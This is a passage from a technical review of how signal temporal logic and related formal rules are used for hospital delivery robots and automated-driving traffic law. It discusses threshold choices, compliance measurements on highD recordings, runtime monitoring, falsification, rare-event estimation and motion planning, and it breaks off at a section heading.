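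Some tools can search for such gaps by checking whether a robot could do something unwanted while obeying every rule. The user has to describe the unwanted behaviour first, so these tools help only with behaviour that somebody has thought of.

### What nurses and engineers meant by care

Before choosing a threshold, people need to agree on what the rule is for. Landuyt reports interviews with 19 people, including robotics engineers and caregivers, who used the same words for different things. Nurses took "attentiveness" to mean reading a patient's body language, while engineers took it to mean that a sensor detects something. Nurses understood "responsibility" as relieving staff of work, and engineers understood it as legal liability. One nurse wanted care "with the coffee included", but an engineer called that kind of exchange nice to have and secondary.

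On these definitions, the slowing rule follows the engineers' idea of attentiveness. It requires the robot to slow down when a measured distance falls below 1.5 m, but it has no signal for whether a patient looks frightened. A nurse could therefore accept every number in the formula and still think that it fails to capture attentiveness.

Landuyt then showed 20 people, mostly care workers, support staff, managers and engineers, videos of simulated encounters and asked them to compare two ways of driving. In the hospital setting, they preferred a standard planner that kept its lane and moved predictably. In the care-home setting, they preferred the experimental planner, which moved aside for people, and saw the standard robot's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity. In an emergency scenario, both groups favoured the experimental planner.

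The evidence is suggestive but limited. Landuyt formally interviewed only the four engineers, and learned the care staff's views partly by observing another project's interviews and partly by asking questions on the spot. The experimental planner also handled walls poorly, which may explain some of the hospital group's dislike. The study did not use STL, so it does not test whether formulas would have helped these people agree.

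One version of Landuyt's recommendations gives the hospital robot a small safety margin around obstacles and the care-home robot a large one, but a later version reverses them. Readers can spot the contradiction because both versions name the same parameter, which is a reason to write design decisions down.

### Rules with built-in exceptions

SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, make exceptions part of the language. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines their grammar. A rule uses "when" for the triggering event, "then" for the required response, "within" for a deadline, "otherwise" for what the robot must do if it misses the deadline, and "unless" for exceptions. If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority.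 According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules govern how a robot responds to a situation and leave its overall goals to other parts of the design.

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that helps people dress. The robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it refuses and explains why, but if the user is highly distressed, it opens them anyway. The paper lists how each exception affects the user. Refusing protects privacy at the expense of autonomy and psychological health, while opening the curtains protects both at the expense of privacy. STL has no way to record these effects, though a hospital could record them alongside its formulas.

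The delivery robot's rule, without the hold, might look like this:

when PersonNear then SlowDown within 1 second, unless urgentDelivery, unless personUnsteady then SlowDown within 1 second

An urgent delivery cancels the duty to slow down, and an unsteady person restores it. STL can express this too:

G((near and (not urgent or unsteady)) → F[0,1] slow)

But only the brackets now show the order of the exceptions, and an engineer who adds another exception may have to rearrange the brackets. The SLEEC version is easier to read aloud at a ward meeting, but it replaces 1.5 m and 0.5 m/s with the names PersonNear and SlowDown. SLEEC conditions can include numbers, but a rule's trigger and the robot's required response are named events.

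SLEEC rules can also leave a number unstated, because Yaman and colleagues allow a constant to have no value until deployment. A committee could therefore approve a deadline without knowing how long it is. They also note that a robot may infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. If the dressing robot did this and misjudged the person's distress, it could open the curtains while that person is undressed.

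Precise rules let a program find clashes that people have missed. Calinescu and colleagues give two rules for a home-care robot. If a smoke detector goes off, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes. If a person is on the floor and does not agree to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes. If the smoke detector goes off one minute after such a fall, the robot must call by minute three but must not call before minute four.

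Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the clash, but the robot then respects a person's refusal for less time even when there is no smoke. Adding an exception for smoke would keep the longer ban, and ranking the rules would also resolve the clash.

In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), two engineers, a safety analyst and five people from fields such as law, medicine and philosophy wrote 233 SLEEC rules, in which the tool found 40 problems. The participants found writing the rules difficult and slow, partly because the tool did not point out errors such as misspelt names, so they often had to guess what was wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool and tried it with four people, who all resolved problems faster than with the old version. This suggests that people from outside engineering can write formal rules with help,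 but the study did not test STL, whose nested time windows are harder to read than SLEEC's "when" and "unless".

### Whether people can dispute what they can see

Suppose a patient on crutches feels that 1.5 m is too close. The formula states this distance, but if it stays in the manufacturer's files, the patient can't use it to dispute the rule. The patient would need access to the formula, enough understanding to connect it with what happened in the corridor, and a process through which an objection could change the rule.

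Supporters of STL sometimes overlook the need for experiments to test whether people interpret formulas correctly. Silano and colleagues write that STL lets end users specify a robot's behaviour "in terms they can understand", such as the direction from which it approaches, but they tested their planner only in simulation, without consulting any end users. The experts who wrote rules for Kolyakov and colleagues included no patients or nurses.

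A good process for writing the rules does not guarantee agreement. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers and others to write them together, but accept that discussion may expose deeper disagreement and that nobody can list every exception in advance. They argue that the discussion still gives the rules legitimacy. That legitimacy depends on who takes part, and a patient who arrives after the hospital has bought the robot has had no say in the rules.

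The best reply is that a formula gives such a process something definite to change, though it does not replace it. If the patient asks for 2.5 m, an engineer can change one number and run the monitor on last month's logs to see how often, where and by how much the robot broke the proposed rule. Finding out how the robot would drive under that rule would take new planning or simulation. But the patient, the nurses and the manufacturer would have a list of incidents to discuss instead of only a complaint. Raising the penalty in the reward from 1.6 to 2 points would give them new scores for the same runs, but no list of violations.

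This reply is convincing only if somebody has to act on the list. Calinescu and colleagues propose a process in which developers draw up rules with users and other affected people, check the rules for conflicts and verify the robot against them. Failure at any stage rules out deployment. That would give objections some force before a hospital starts using a robot, if the developer adopts the process and includes the right people.

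Landuyt proposes a different remedy, a slider that would let care staff shift the robot between urgency and comfort while it runs. Staff could use it without learning any notation, but setting it halfway would not commit the robot to any particular distance or speed, and the patient on crutches would still have to ask a nurse to adjust the slider.

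## Case studies of road rules written as formulas

Traffic law contains many vague instructions. German drivers must keep a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle ahead and may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court can decide afterwards what these words mean in a particular case, but a program that checks a car's driving needs numbers in advance. Several research groups have therefore turned parts of traffic codes and safety standards into formulas and tested them on recordings of real traffic. Some formulas matched situations their writers had not intended, and others depended heavily on a single number.

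### Dangerous situations on motorways

Reimann and colleagues worked from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles. It lists situations that such a vehicle can be expected to meet, for example a driver who cuts in too closely. For motorways, the standard defines 24 scenarios by combining three kinds of road (main road, merge zone and departure zone), two actions by the tested vehicle (keeping its lane or changing it) and four by another driver (cutting in, moving out of the lane, approaching too fast from behind or driving too slowly in front).

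Reimann and colleagues wrote all 24 in STL from one template, which joins five conditions with "and". The two vehicles are at a safe distance to begin with, they are on the right kind of road, they start in the right positions, the tested vehicle behaves as described, and so does the other vehicle. With simplified names, the scenario with a slow car in front is:

initially_safe ∧ main_road ∧ other_car_ahead ∧ (keeps_lane U danger) ∧ (other_car_slower U danger)

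"Danger" means that the vehicles stay closer than a calculated safe distance, both lengthwise and sideways, for a set time. "Initially safe" means that "danger" does not hold at any instant in the first 0.6 seconds.

The robot's slowing rule specifies how the robot must behave, but these formulas describe dangerous situations to detect, so a trace that satisfies one contains that situation. A formula that is too easy to satisfy therefore leads to missed violations if it is a rule and false alarms if it describes a scenario.

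### Faults in the early formulas

The early versions had no "initially safe" condition, so some recordings satisfied most of them trivially. If two cars are already too close when the recording starts, "danger" holds at once, and "until" requires nothing of its first condition. Without its opening condition, the formula above would indicate a slow car in front even if that car was pulling away.

The first definition of danger was also too broad. The STL Debugger tool generated an example that satisfied the formula even though the two cars were too far apart to affect each other. Reimann and colleagues then switched to the calculated safe distance.

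Another problem came from the standard itself, which explains acceleration and deceleration as differences in speed from the tested vehicle. Under a literal reading, a car ahead that brakes hard does not count as decelerating as long as it is still faster than the tested vehicle.

Reimann and colleagues tested how much this mattered on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. In 99,656 pairs of cars, the two came closer than the safe distance at some point. In 32,398 of these, the cars were first safe for 0.6 seconds and then in danger. The literal formulas matched 74.2% of this smaller group. Counting any car that was speeding up or slowing down as accelerating or decelerating raised the share to 93.5%. Relaxing the conditions on the cars' positions, so that a driver who cuts in behind also counts, brought it to 96.1%.

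The 96.1% figure is less impressive than it looks. Reimann and colleagues selected the recordings using their own definition of danger, so no formula could raise a false alarm. The figure shows that nearly every event they had defined as dangerous fits at least one scenario, but not that a driver or an accident investigator would call those events dangerous. The extended formulas are also broad, since even very gentle braking counts as deceleration. The test covered only seven of the 24 scenarios, because the program could handle only two cars at a time and the drones had filmed only main roads.

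The "initially safe" condition also has a drawback. A driver who follows too closely across the drone's entire view never satisfies it, so the results omit persistent tailgaters.

Other researchers had searched the same recordings with different definitions, and Reimann and colleagues compared the counts:

| Definition | Cut-ins | Braking or slow car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 seconds to a collision | 144 | 22 |
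| Less than 2 seconds behind the car ahead | 7,219 | 112 |
| No test for danger, but stricter conditions on the manoeuvre | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| Extended formulas of Reimann and colleagues | 9,364 | 26,008 |

All four definitions are precise, but the number of cut-ins on the same roads ranges from 144 to 9,364 depending on which one is used. Anyone who cites such a count as a measure of how dangerous German motorways are should also state the definition.

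### The safe distance at 100 km/h

The safe distance comes from a published model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The driver behind reacts after a delay, during which their car may still be accelerating, and then brakes at a comfortable rate. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a crash:

distance = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_rear) − v_f²/(2·b_front)

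Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_rear and b_front are their braking rates, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Reimann and colleagues set ρ to 0.6 s, a to 5 m/s², b_rear to 6 m/s² and b_front to 8 m/s².

Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s:

- During the reaction time, the rear car covers 17.6 m and speeds up to 30.8 m/s.
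- It then needs 78.9 m to stop.
- The front car needs 48.2 m to stop.

The safe distance is 17.6 + 78.9 − 48.2, or about 48 m. If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6, it needs 94.7 m to stop and the safe distance becomes about 64 m. A gap of 55 m is therefore safe if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² but too short if it brakes at 5 m/s².

Reimann and colleagues chose 6 so that the result would roughly match "halber Tacho" (half the speedometer), a German rule of thumb that sets the safe distance in metres at half the speed in km/h, so 50 m at 100 km/h. The choice is reasonable because it ties the formula to a rule that German drivers already use. It also leaves only two durations to tune, apart from the values in the distance formula. Changing the required duration of danger from 0 to 0.6 seconds raised the share of matched recordings only from 96.1% to 96.8%. Reimann and colleagues did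 not test the braking rate in the same way and left its tuning to other research.

The choice is still open to dispute. Reimann and colleagues worked backwards from the distance they wanted to get the number 6 for comfortable braking, so the formula can't independently support the rule of thumb. The two also match over only part of the speed range. At 50 km/h, the formula gives 21 m and the rule of thumb 25 m, while at 200 km/h they give 127 m and 100 m.

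A passenger might also find braking at 6 m/s², about 60% of the acceleration of gravity, uncomfortable, and a driver on a wet road might not be able to brake that hard. Other inputs matter just as much, since a reaction time of one second would raise the safe distance at 100 km/h from 48 m to 72 m. A manufacturer that wanted its vehicle to show few dangerous events would have a reason to prefer the higher braking rate and the shorter reaction time.

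### How legal words became numbers

Other groups started from traffic law, and most used logics other than STL. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) expresses rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic. The rules are based on the German road traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. The distance rule has a grace period much like the robot's, giving a driver three seconds to restore the safe distance after another vehicle cuts in.

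In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote rules for roads with separate carriageways in linear temporal logic, which has no explicit time bounds. They analysed the legal texts and court rulings themselves and left a check by legal experts to future work. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff wrote rules for German intersections in metric temporal logic, with legal support from the University of Würzburg.

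The table shows how some legal ideas became numbers.

| Legal idea | Number | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | A German court, for trucks; Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars |
| "Slightly higher" speed when passing slow traffic on the right | Less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer and colleagues, motorway study |
| Dense traffic | At least 8 vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
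| Congestion | At least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues, motorway study |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for 3 s, within 1 m of the line | Maierhofer and colleagues, junction study |

A car travelling 15 km/h faster than its neighbour is therefore "slightly" faster in one study and "substantially" faster in another. The two words come from different provisions, so courts do not have to reconcile them. Only the 10 km/h figure is supported by a court ruling. Both of Maierhofer's studies list their numbers as "user-defined", although lawyers had advised on the rules.

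Some traffic laws give numerical thresholds that a formula can use directly. *No driver, No Regulation* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic regulations in metric temporal logic. On expressways, these regulations require a gap of at least 100 m at speeds above 100 km/h. At lower speeds, drivers may shorten the gap "appropriately", but never below 50 m. The formula includes the 50 m minimum but omits "appropriately", so a car at 99 km/h with a 51 m gap satisfies it.

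Where the regulations are vague, Yu and colleagues use recorded driving to find reasonable thresholds. In *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) write Chinese rules in linear temporal logic and likewise suggest that experts or statistics could supply the values. But statistics describe what drivers do, which the law may be meant to change. If most drivers follow too closely, a threshold based on their behaviour will permit tailgating.

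Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of research on automated driving, see robustness as useful for such laws, because it gives a margin where the law asks for a "sufficient" distance. But the margin depends on the number that somebody chose. Here are the margins for two cars at 100 km/h with 40 m between them:

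| Source of the required distance | Required (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues, motorway study | 10 | +30 |
| Reimann and colleagues | 48 | −8 |
| Chinese regulations, at 100 km/h | 50 | −10 |
| Reimann and colleagues, with rear braking of 5 m/s² | 64 | −24 |
| Chinese regulations, just above 100 km/h | 100 | −60 |

The motorway study's distance is so short because it assumes that the rear vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 10 m/s², almost as hard as the vehicle in front. An automated car with a fast computer and good tyres might manage this on a dry road, but the study applied the same distance to human drivers.

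### How often drivers complied

Many drivers in the highD recordings followed too closely even by that lenient standard. In the motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles and found that 63% always kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance rule requires a longer gap when a driver is closing in on slower traffic, such as 42 m at 120 km/h behind a truck doing 80 km/h.

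These percentages are the shares of vehicles that never broke the rule. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so fewer drivers would have passed if the drones had followed them for an hour.

Esterle and colleagues instead measured the share of time that drivers spent closer than the safe distance. In their recordings of merging traffic, this was about 8% in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. They found many more distance violations than an earlier study, which they attribute to including a reaction time in the calculation. A measured compliance rate therefore depends on how the rule is written as a formula, as well as on how people drive.

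The recordings also contain a clear case of vacuous satisfaction. German drivers in congestion must leave a lane free for emergency vehicles. The recordings contained no congestion, so 100% of vehicles in the motorway study satisfied this rule trivially, and the result doesn't show how drivers behave in congestion. The study also found 100% compliance with the rule against reversing, but that rule applied all the time, so there the figure reflects actual driving.

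Vacuous satisfaction is harder to notice when it affects only some vehicles. In the junction study, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but Maierhofer and colleagues point out that most vehicles never passed the stop sign. If fewer than half had to stop and about 10% of all vehicles broke the rule, more than a fifth of those that had to stop failed to do so properly. Many of these rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just beyond it. A driver who stopped for two seconds, looked both ways and drove on would also violate the formula.

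Esterle and colleagues deal with this by also dividing the violations by the time during which a rule's condition was met. Unsafe lane changes take up almost none of the whole recording, because a lane change counts for only an instant, but they make up a quarter of all lane changes. A hospital should ask for the same figure. If people are near the delivery robot for five minutes in an hour, and it breaks the slowing rule for one of those minutes, it complies for 98% of the hour but for only 80% of the time that people are nearby.

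The opposite problem arises when a rule applies in situations where it makes little sense. Yu and colleagues used expressway recordings that include traffic jams. Their formulas require a speed of at least 60 km/h, unless a sign sets another limit, and a gap of more than 50 m even at walking pace. A driver stuck in a jam breaks the speed rule and almost certainly the distance rule. Yu and colleagues attribute the high violation rates of both rules to this slow traffic, so the rates are a poor measure of how carefully people drive.

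### Rules that leave some cases undecided

In the largest of the legal projects, Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, together with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company, identified over 160 German traffic rules that matter for motorway driving and wrote 111 of them as formulas. They used a description logic, which defines terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of" and the relations between them, and added a simple notation for time. They did not turn every vague word into a number. They describe the project in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022).

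The lawyers defined the terms, but their definitions often contained further terms that needed defining. A "large enough" distance, for example, depends on the stopping distance, which depends on the road surface, tyres and weather. The project needed more than 600 terms and failed to fully define just under 60 of them. About half of those were vague legal concepts. Because many rules share these terms, only 62% of the 111 formulas were complete.

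German law requires drivers to keep enough distance "generally", which allows exceptions that nobody can list in full, such as vehicles travelling in convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects definite compliance and one that detects definite violation. Suppose two cars that are not in a convoy are too close together at 5 m/s. The gap is too small for definite compliance, but the violation version applies only above 10 m/s, in case the cars are just moving off. The program leaves the case undecided, and a person can look at it.

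A hospital could treat "near" in the same way. It might count a person within 1 m as definitely near and a person beyond 2.5 m as definitely not near, and have staff review what the robot did at distances in between. This is more honest than treating 1.5 m as an exact boundary, but the reviews take staff time, and the robot cannot wait for them while driving.

Westhofen and colleagues tested 26 of the rules, all in simulated traffic, so the project did not measure how often real drivers comply. Lawyers and engineers, like Landuyt's nurses and engineers, may use the same word for different things. A lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, while an engineer trains the car's detector only on pictures of vehicles with ordinary wheels. Both would approve a formula about keeping enough distance from vehicles, and the car might then drive too close to a tram.

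### Who found the problems

These projects give good evidence that writing a rule as a formula exposes ambiguity. Esterle and colleagues had to settle whether passing a car already counts as overtaking, and found court rulings that it does. They also noticed that German law does not specify whether taking turns at a merge is an exception to the right of way. But the people who found these problems were the ones writing the formulas, and they often needed more than the formulas to find them. Reimann and colleagues have backgrounds in logic and still needed a tool to see that their first definition of danger was too loose. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their definitions by running them on recordings.

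None of this shows that a driver, a judge or a road-safety campaigner could have found the same problems by reading the formulas. In the motorway study, even the lawyers assessed the rules in ordinary language. Maierhofer and colleagues rewrote each rule as a precise sentence for them, then translated that sentence into logic. A lawyer who approved the sentence would not have caught a mistake in the translation.

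The notation can mislead a careful reader. In the formulas of Reimann and colleagues, fasterThan(a, b) is true when b is faster than a, the reverse of how most people would read it. Liu and colleagues use the symbol ∨, which normally means "or", for "and". Under the usual meaning, their traffic-light rule would forbid crossing the stop line even when the light is green. Both papers apply their conventions consistently, so their programs may well be correct, but a reviewer could misjudge whether a rule is correct.

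The disputable numbers are also hard to find. Most of these formulas contain labels such as "keeps safe distance", with the reaction time and braking rates listed separately. Even Reimann and colleagues, who wrote in STL, used names to keep their formulas short. To learn what "danger" means, a reader has to follow several definitions to the distance formula, then find the 6 m/s² in the description of the experiments.

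Some newer systems use ordinary language throughout. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental planner that looks up the traffic laws for the current situation and uses a large language model to interpret them. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the model outputs a decision to stop and a written explanation. A driver could follow such an explanation far more easily than a formula. But if the model determines what counts as a sufficient distance only when the situation arises, nobody can dispute it before the car is on the road.

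## Testing and planning robot motion with formulas

Engineers can use a formula before everyone agrees on its numbers. A program can evaluate it while a robot drives, search simulations for a run that violates it, or compute a motion that satisfies it. Each program uses the formula as written, so any mistake in it carries over into the results.

### Monitoring a robot while it drives

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. One program might publish the distance to the nearest person and another the robot's speed. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a library that adds an STL monitor as one more program. The engineer writes the formula in a text file and names the topic that carries each signal. The monitor reads those topics, updates the robustness at a fixed rate and publishes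 it on its own topic. Another program can then stop the robot if the robustness falls too low.

STL's operators look ahead in time, which a monitor can't do, so RTAMT waits. It adds up the time windows to find how far ahead the formula reaches, then rewrites the formula to look back from that later moment. For the delayed slowing rule, the condition inside "always" becomes:

(d ≥ 1.5 two seconds ago) or (v ≤ 0.5 at some instant in the last two seconds)

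On the corridor trace, the monitor evaluates this at second 5 and gets +0.1, which is the score for second 3.

A monitor takes longer to reach a verdict when a rule has longer time windows. The rule with a one-second deadline and a three-second hold depends on the next four seconds of the signal. If the robot doesn't respond to a nurse, the monitor reports the violation four seconds after she came near, and at 1.2 m/s the robot has travelled nearly 5 m by then. The monitor of Deshmukh and colleagues can report some violations sooner. For an emergency stop, a hospital should monitor a condition that doesn't depend on future values, such as the one in the immediate rule.

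The calculation is fast. In the slowest set-up that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured, it took about half a millisecond per reading on a desktop computer, and a robot that takes 50 readings a second has 20 milliseconds for each. Lost messages are a bigger worry. The ROS code in their paper keeps the latest message for each signal and uses it at the next update, so if the distance sensor stops sending while the corridor is empty, the monitor will keep calculating as if the corridor were empty.

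RTAMT can also calculate a score that helps engineers detect vacuous satisfaction. The engineer marks each signal as an input, which the robot has to react to, or an output, which it controls. The score treats the inputs as fixed, so a test on an input counts as plus infinity if it passes and minus infinity if it fails. With distance as the input and speed as the output, a robot that meets nobody scores plus infinity on the immediate rule, which indicates that the run never tested that rule.

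On the corridor trace, this score is −0.2 instead of −0.1, because moving the nurse no longer counts as a remedy. A robot that passed her at 3 m/s would score −2.5, whereas its ordinary robustness would be −0.3, the same as for a robot at 1 m/s. The new score is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how badly the robot behaved. The division into inputs and outputs is imperfect, though, because the robot also changes the distance when it moves.

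Yamaguchi and colleagues tried their monitor on a simulated Toyota Human Support Robot, which has wheels and one arm. One formula required the robot to keep clear of people and objects. Three others required its perception software to locate things accurately, its planner to choose a path clear of known obstacles, and its controller to follow that path. When the researchers deliberately broke the planner, the robot hit a desk. The planner's formula failed before the collision formula did, which pointed to the faulty program.

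This was a single, deliberate fault. The perception formula also compares the robot's estimates with the true positions of things, which are known in a simulator but not in a hospital corridor. It is lenient too, because it requires the error to be below 10 cm only at some instant in every five seconds. The robot could misjudge a person's position for almost five seconds at a time and still satisfy the formula, and in that time it can travel about a metre at its top speed of 0.22 m/s.

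### Searching simulations for a failure

A monitor detects only the failures that happen to occur. Falsification searches for failures by varying the conditions of a simulation to lower the robustness.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1.2 m/s when a nurse steps out 1.3 m ahead. It brakes to a standstill, and the rule gives it one second to reach 0.5 m/s. The search varies how slippery the floor is:

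| Braking rate (m/s²) | Speed after one second (m/s) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The score shows which way to search because it falls as the floor gets more slippery. A pass-or-fail verdict would be the same for the first two runs, which both satisfy the rule. An optimisation program can use the score to vary many conditions at once, such as the floor, the nurse's walking speed and the sensor's delay.

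Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a model of an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces on the tail that control its pitch. The elevators had to follow the pilot's commands within a set time and error. The researchers calculated the robustness for 16 combinations of the size and frequency of the pilot's movements. An optimiser then lowered the robustness step by step until the model broke the requirement.

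The search can miss failures even when the robot is unsafe. In *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) point out that the number of possible disturbances grows quickly with the length of a run. The optimiser may also stop at conditions where every small change raises the score, even though very different conditions would cause a crash. When the search does find a failure, the engineer still doesn't know how often to expect it.

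### Estimating how often a robot fails

The obvious way to estimate a robot's failure rate is to simulate many random runs and count the failures, but the rarer the failures, the more runs this takes. An estimate with a typical error of 20% needs about 25,000 runs if one run in a thousand fails, and about 25 million if one in a million fails.

Scher and colleagues use robustness to divide the problem into easier ones. Their program simulates random runs and finds the score that about half of them fall below. It then generates new runs that all score below this level, finds the level that half of those fall below, and repeats this until the level reaches zero. To make a new run, it mixes the disturbances of an existing run with fresh random ones and keeps the result only if it scores below the current level. Ten halvings reach a probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty reach about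 one in a million.

With 250 samples at each of ten levels, or 2,500 in all, the formula gives a typical error of about 20%. If the samples are independent, the estimate provably has at most a 0.25% chance of being more than double the true probability. This guarantee doesn't cover estimates that are too low, which should worry a hospital more. The comparison with 25,000 ordinary runs also makes the method look more efficient than it is, because each sample it keeps can take several simulations to find.

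Scher and colleagues deliberately chose robot examples whose failures were common enough to check by ordinary simulation. Their only rare event was in a mathematical example with a known answer. The robot tests can therefore show whether the method agrees with ordinary simulation, but not how accurate it is when a robot fails once in a million runs.

The method also requires the probability of every disturbance in advance, and these probabilities must not depend on what the robot does. If nurses step aside when they see the robot, the simulator has to include that behaviour. The estimated failure rate will be too low if the simulated nurses step aside too readily.

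### Turning a formula into a plan

Synthesis computes a motion from the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) traces the dominant approach to a 2014 paper by Raman and colleagues. This approach turns the formula into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are ordinary numbers and others must be 0 or 1.

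Suppose the pharmacy begins 40 m along a straight corridor and the robot must reach it within 60 seconds. With p for the robot's position, the formula is F[0,60](p ≥ 40). The engineer builds the program in four steps:

1. Divide the minute into one-second steps, which gives 61 unknown positions, p₀ to p₆₀.
2. Describe how the robot moves. If its top speed is 1.2 m/s, each position may differ from the previous one by at most 1.2 m.
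3. Add a yes-or-no variable zₖ for each step, with the condition pₖ − 40 ≥ −100(1 − zₖ). If zₖ is 1, the robot must be in the pharmacy at that step. If zₖ is 0, the condition only requires pₖ ≥ −60, which is always true in this corridor.
4. Require z₀ + z₁ + … + z₆₀ ≥ 1, so that at least one of the variables is 1.

This "eventually" therefore takes 61 yes-or-no variables. "Always" takes none when it applies to a simple limit such as v ≤ 0.5, since the limit just has to hold at every step. "Or" takes more variables. To avoid a parked trolley, the robot must be to its left, to its right, in front of it or behind it, which takes four variables per step. The slowing rule for a person standing still takes five if the program treats the area around the person as a square, because being slow is a fifth alternative. The whole task then takes ten variables per step, or 610 in total. At ten steps a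 second, it takes 6,010.

To avoid trying every combination, a solver first allows the variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. It then fixes them one at a time, discarding any branch that can't lead to a better plan. But the fractional values can be nearly useless. If every zₖ is 1/61, they add up to 1 as required, yet each position only has to satisfy pₖ ≥ −58.4. A robot that never leaves its charger at position 0 meets this condition. The solver can then discard few branches until it has fixed many variables, and in the worst case its work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

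In return, the solver either finds the best plan for the chosen steps or proves that none exists. If none exists, the hospital has to relax a requirement. The plan still covers only those steps, so it needs the safety margin described earlier for motion between readings.

Many robots plan only a short time ahead, carry out the first action and plan again. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) explain that short planning horizons give short-sighted plans, while long ones take too much computation. If the delivery robot plans ten seconds ahead, a pharmacy deadline 60 seconds away has no effect on its first plans, and it may lose time that it can't make up.

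### Following the slope of the score

The smooth versions of robustness avoid yes-or-no variables. A program starts with a rough path, calculates how a small change at each point would affect the score, and shifts the path in the direction that raises the score. This is usually much faster, but it finds only a local optimum, a path that no small change improves.

Suppose the corridor divides around a nurses' station, and a bed blocks the left-hand side. If the first guess at a path goes left, the program can move it closer to the bed or further away, but can't switch it to the right without passing through the station, where the score is worse. The program may stop with a negative score although the right-hand side is clear. Starting from several guesses helps, but a failed search doesn't prove that a task is impossible.

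### Barriers that hold between readings

A control barrier function is a function b of the robot's state, and sometimes of time, that is at least zero while the robot is where it should be. The controller may choose any action that satisfies

rate of change of b ≥ −α·b

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the permitted set, the more slowly it may approach. At the edge itself b is zero, so b may not fall any further and the robot can't leave.

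For example, suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a trolley straight ahead, at distance d. Then b = d − 0.5, and b falls at the robot's speed v. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when the trolley is 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and must stop at 0.5 m. The distance never falls below 0.5 m if the controller adjusts the speed continuously and the robot can brake as fast as the condition requires.

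Moving people make this harder. If a nurse walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 1.5, so the robot has to stop when she is 1.5 m away and back off if she comes closer. The controller needs her speed to apply this condition. If it assumes she is standing still, the guarantee no longer applies.

A deadline needs a set of permitted positions that shrinks over time. If the robot starts 30 m from the pharmacy, the engineer can permit a distance of up to 31 − 0.5t metres after t seconds. At 60 seconds the limit is 1 m, so a robot that stays inside the set arrives on time. But if a trolley blocks the only route, the deadline eventually requires the robot to move forward while the safety distance requires it to stop, and no speed satisfies both.

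The controller solves only a small optimisation problem at each moment, which makes barriers fast enough to use while driving. Most barrier methods accept only some STL formulas, but Yu and colleagues extended barriers to nested temporal operators, although their method replaces "until" with a stricter formula. Their program works backwards from the goal to compute where the robot must be to reach it in time, and adjusts the barriers' time windows as the robot completes each part of the task. They tested it on two simple models of a moving robot.

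Their method also replaces "always (A or B)" with "always A, or always B". Any motion that satisfies the replacement also satisfies the original, but the replacement can be much more restrictive. If the slowing rule were rewritten this way, the robot would have to either stay 1.5 m away from everybody for the entire run or never exceed 0.5 m/s, even in an empty corridor. A hospital might wonder why its robot was so slow and be unable to find the reason in the rule it had approved.

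### How the 2026 planners compare

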